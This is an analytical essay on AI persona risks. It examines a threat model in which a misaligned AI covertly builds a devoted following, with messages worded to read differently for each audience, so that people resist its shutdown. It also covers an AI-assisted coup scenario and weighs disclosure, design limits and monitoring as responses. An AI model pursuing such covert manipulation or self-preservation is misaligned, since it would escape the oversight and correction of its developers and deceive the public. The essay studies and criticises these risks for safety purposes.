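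The author argues that a patient AI in that position would try to make people unwilling to shut it down. At each step, it would do whatever gained the most support for the least backlash. It would also write messages that different audiences read differently. Believers would see a holy being, moderates would see a metaphor for a prosperous partnership between people and AI, and cynics would see a hint that the AI would win and that they should join in. Since everyone would receive the same words, followers who compared screenshots wouldn't find contradictory promises. The author used ChatGPT to make an example, an image showing an AI as the giant sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, but admitted that it looked stupid.

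The post lists eight conditions to watch. A score of 0 out of 10 means the condition surely prevents the threat, and 10 means it favours the threat as much as possible.

| What to watch | Score in late 2025 | The author's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to plan for the long term | 3 | Growing, but still modest |
| AI's ability to influence beliefs | 3 | Can induce psychosis in vulnerable people, but probably can't plan wider influence |
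| Companies' tolerance of manipulative AI | 4 | Engagement is profitable, but OpenAI had limited access to GPT-4o |
| Groups that are attached to AI or want it to have more control | 6, falling | Strong in technology and politics, with growing public worry |
| The wider public's tolerance of pro-AI movements | 5, falling | A growing backlash |
| How unthinkable it is to shut down or severely limit today's AI | 8 | Many social forces would oppose it |
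| Legitimacy of a movement around a particular AI | 2, rising | No explicit movement yet |
| Dominance by one AI | 2 | Rivals could try quicker routes to power |

The lowest scores matter most, because a single 0 would rule out the threat. The scores average about 4, which suggests a moderately advanced threat, but multiplying them as if they were independent probabilities gives about 0.03%. The scores aren't probabilities, and neither result is a real estimate, but the difference shows how little one can infer from the list about the overall risk. The author left the list out of a later version.

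The weakest premise is that an AI will be good enough to manage a secret political campaign for years before it is good enough at hacking or AI research to do without one. The author points out that some humans have won over whole populations without being able to hack all physical infrastructure, but AI has been developing its abilities in nearly the opposite order. Agents are best at software and much worse at judging people, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems by July 2026, before any AI was known to have run a human movement.

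A time horizon of about a working week would justify a planning score higher than 3, which supports one part of the argument. But such rapid growth since the post also makes a long plateau less likely, which weakens another part.

Another problem, which the author credits to fellow forum member Vladimir Nesov, is competition. If many developers can build an AI capable of taking over, at least one of those AIs will probably try something faster than persuading people to follow it. The author replies that progress might become so expensive that only one organisation could afford the best AI. Even so, the second-best AI might be only slightly worse, and it could notice and report a suspicious campaign even if it couldn't win a contest for power.

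The campaign might not be very safe for the AI either. If the company running the AI had a 2% chance of discovering the plan each month, it would have a 70% chance of doing so within five years. The author would answer that discovery matters less once millions of people are ready to defend the AI. That may be true by the fifth year, but the AI would still be vulnerable in the first, when it has few supporters and its developer can read the logs.

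The later version of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* also claims, without giving a source, that perhaps 25–30% of the public readily adopts new fanatical beliefs. Large historical movements also included people who joined for a job, out of fear or because their neighbours had, and an AI couldn't count on all of those reasons. If the true share were 3%, an AI might still gain a devoted following but would have much more trouble capturing institutions.

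One commenter thought the model was too narrow, because a company could order a capable AI to change public opinion in the company's favour. This version is more plausible than the original because it doesn't need a misaligned AI, a long plateau or a secret plan that the developer fails to notice. Much of what it requires already exists.

### When the following serves a human

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. It identifies three risk factors. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on, and a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves.

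Persuasion plays a large part in one of its stories. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a government agency and takes sole control of AI that is superhuman at political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides with precisely targeted messages. He uses AI to watch the public and prosecute opponents, then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone is able or willing to stop him.

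The full scenario is medium-term because it requires AI that surpasses top human experts. But a human leader needs less from AI than an autonomous persona would. He already has a goal, a bank account, a party and an audience, and he may have lawful authority over the police. He lacks enough people to talk to every voter, and talking to voters is what AI does best. A politician could already use personas to build a loyal following, which is a weaker form of this harm.

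More capable AI could eventually let a would-be ruler do without a large following. Even dictators have depended on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Forethought worries most that AI could replace these people and remove that check. An AI persona with millions of followers would be most useful to a would-be ruler in the years before AI could do the work of officials and soldiers. Personas could still help afterwards, since coups often succeed by convincing people that resistance is hopeless, and a crowd of enthusiastic personas might create that impression.

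*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that any account of how power over many people leads to catastrophe must explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Forethought's story meets this standard by having the president weaken each check in turn, but it depends on his sole access to the best AI. If the opposition, the courts and the newspapers had something nearly as good, he would have much more trouble winning landslides or hiding who was behind the cyberattack. The Memetic Cocoon does less well because it doesn't convincingly explain why rival AIs and the developer would both fail to intervene early.

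### The harms compared

Only the rating for public support in the table is Barnett's. The other judgements about reversibility are rough.

| Harm | Ability it requires | Present evidence | Who directs it | How reversible | What would move it nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence and delusion | Agreeable conversation and memory | Documented cases, but no reliable rate | Usually nobody | Many people recover, some with lasting losses | Already near-term |
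| Human-run personas for fraud or politics | Conversation with many people at once | Experiments on trust and opinion; campaigns that use AI to text voters | A human operator | Opinions fade, but victims rarely recover their money | Already near-term |
| An owner steering devoted users | A changed instruction | No confirmed case | The company | Fairly easy once someone exposes it | Already near-term |
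| An autonomous persona that organises followers | Months of planning and good judgement about people | Small fundraisers and one public event | The AI | Easy early on, harder as the following grows | Logs of a successful three-month campaign that the AI planned |
| An ideology that keeps members through AI | Influence that lasts for years | None on whether members stay | Parents, movements or states, or nobody | Very difficult after a generation | Groups with AI companions losing far fewer members than similar groups without them |
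| A movement that protects an AI from shutdown | Mass attachment or dependence; planning only if the AI leads | One successful campaign and one failure over GPT-4o | Users or a company, and later perhaps the AI | Difficult, on Barnett's rating of public support | A government abandoning a justified shutdown because users object |
| A human seizing power with AI | AI better than experts at strategy, persuasion or hacking | No known case | A head of state, officer or AI executive | Possibly irreversible | One office gaining sole use of such an AI |

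Efforts to protect an AI from shutdown could become a near-term risk without any advance in AI, if AI companions become more popular or if hospitals and employers can no longer work without a particular system. But the autonomous persona can't become a near-term risk until an AI shows that it can plan and judge well enough.

### What each response could prevent

Disclosure mainly addresses human-run political personas. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, at least 98% of participants knew this even without a label, which may be why labels made no difference. Another group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. This cut the shift in opinion by about half, to 6.3 points.

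The main objection is that disclosure depends on what the operator reports. A romance scammer won't publish his instructions, and an owner who is secretly steering users has a strong reason to misdescribe them. Even honest campaigns may hesitate to disclose, because study participants who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported harsher penalties against it. The researchers therefore recommend making disclosures binding and auditable. They also caution that the effect might weaken as people get used to the notices.

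Limits on the design of AI companions address dependence and delusion. A regulator could forbid a companion from claiming to suffer when its user leaves, or require it to stop encouraging a user who seems to be losing touch with reality. But harmful manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate influence, and researchers disagree on how to do it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For example, a companion that asks a lonely user why they haven't called might be exploiting them or helping them.

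Limits can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. When Replika scaled back its companions' romantic abilities, many users were distraught. Limits could also create distrust, as in Barnes's central scenario, where governments ban personas that promote conspiracy theories, ask for money or try to get users to spend more time with them. The authorities shut down anything that gets too big, and some people conclude that the government is killing the AIs that have discovered the truth.

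The response to autonomous personas, AI-led movements and attempts to seize power is to monitor organised activity. Forethought points out that a single conversation may reveal nothing, since some preparations for a coup look just like lawful lobbying. It recommends that AI companies keep logs and review patterns of use over many sessions, taking account of each user's role.

The objection is that the same monitoring would let a government watch its opponents. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has already made mass surveillance far cheaper and less laborious. A tenants' union that used AI to plan a rent strike would look much like a group secretly led by an AI. Suppose 100,000 groups use AI to organise, and an AI secretly leads ten of them. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-led groups and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag nine AI-led groups and about 1,000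 others, so more than 99% of the flagged groups would be innocent.

Investigators could reduce this harm by looking at who chose a persona's messages instead of who follows it. They would examine Wren's instructions and planning logs, and would not need the names of the three hundred tenants who came to the council meeting. But if somebody ran Wren privately on an open model, investigators might have only the tenants' own messages to examine, which the unions would most want to keep private.
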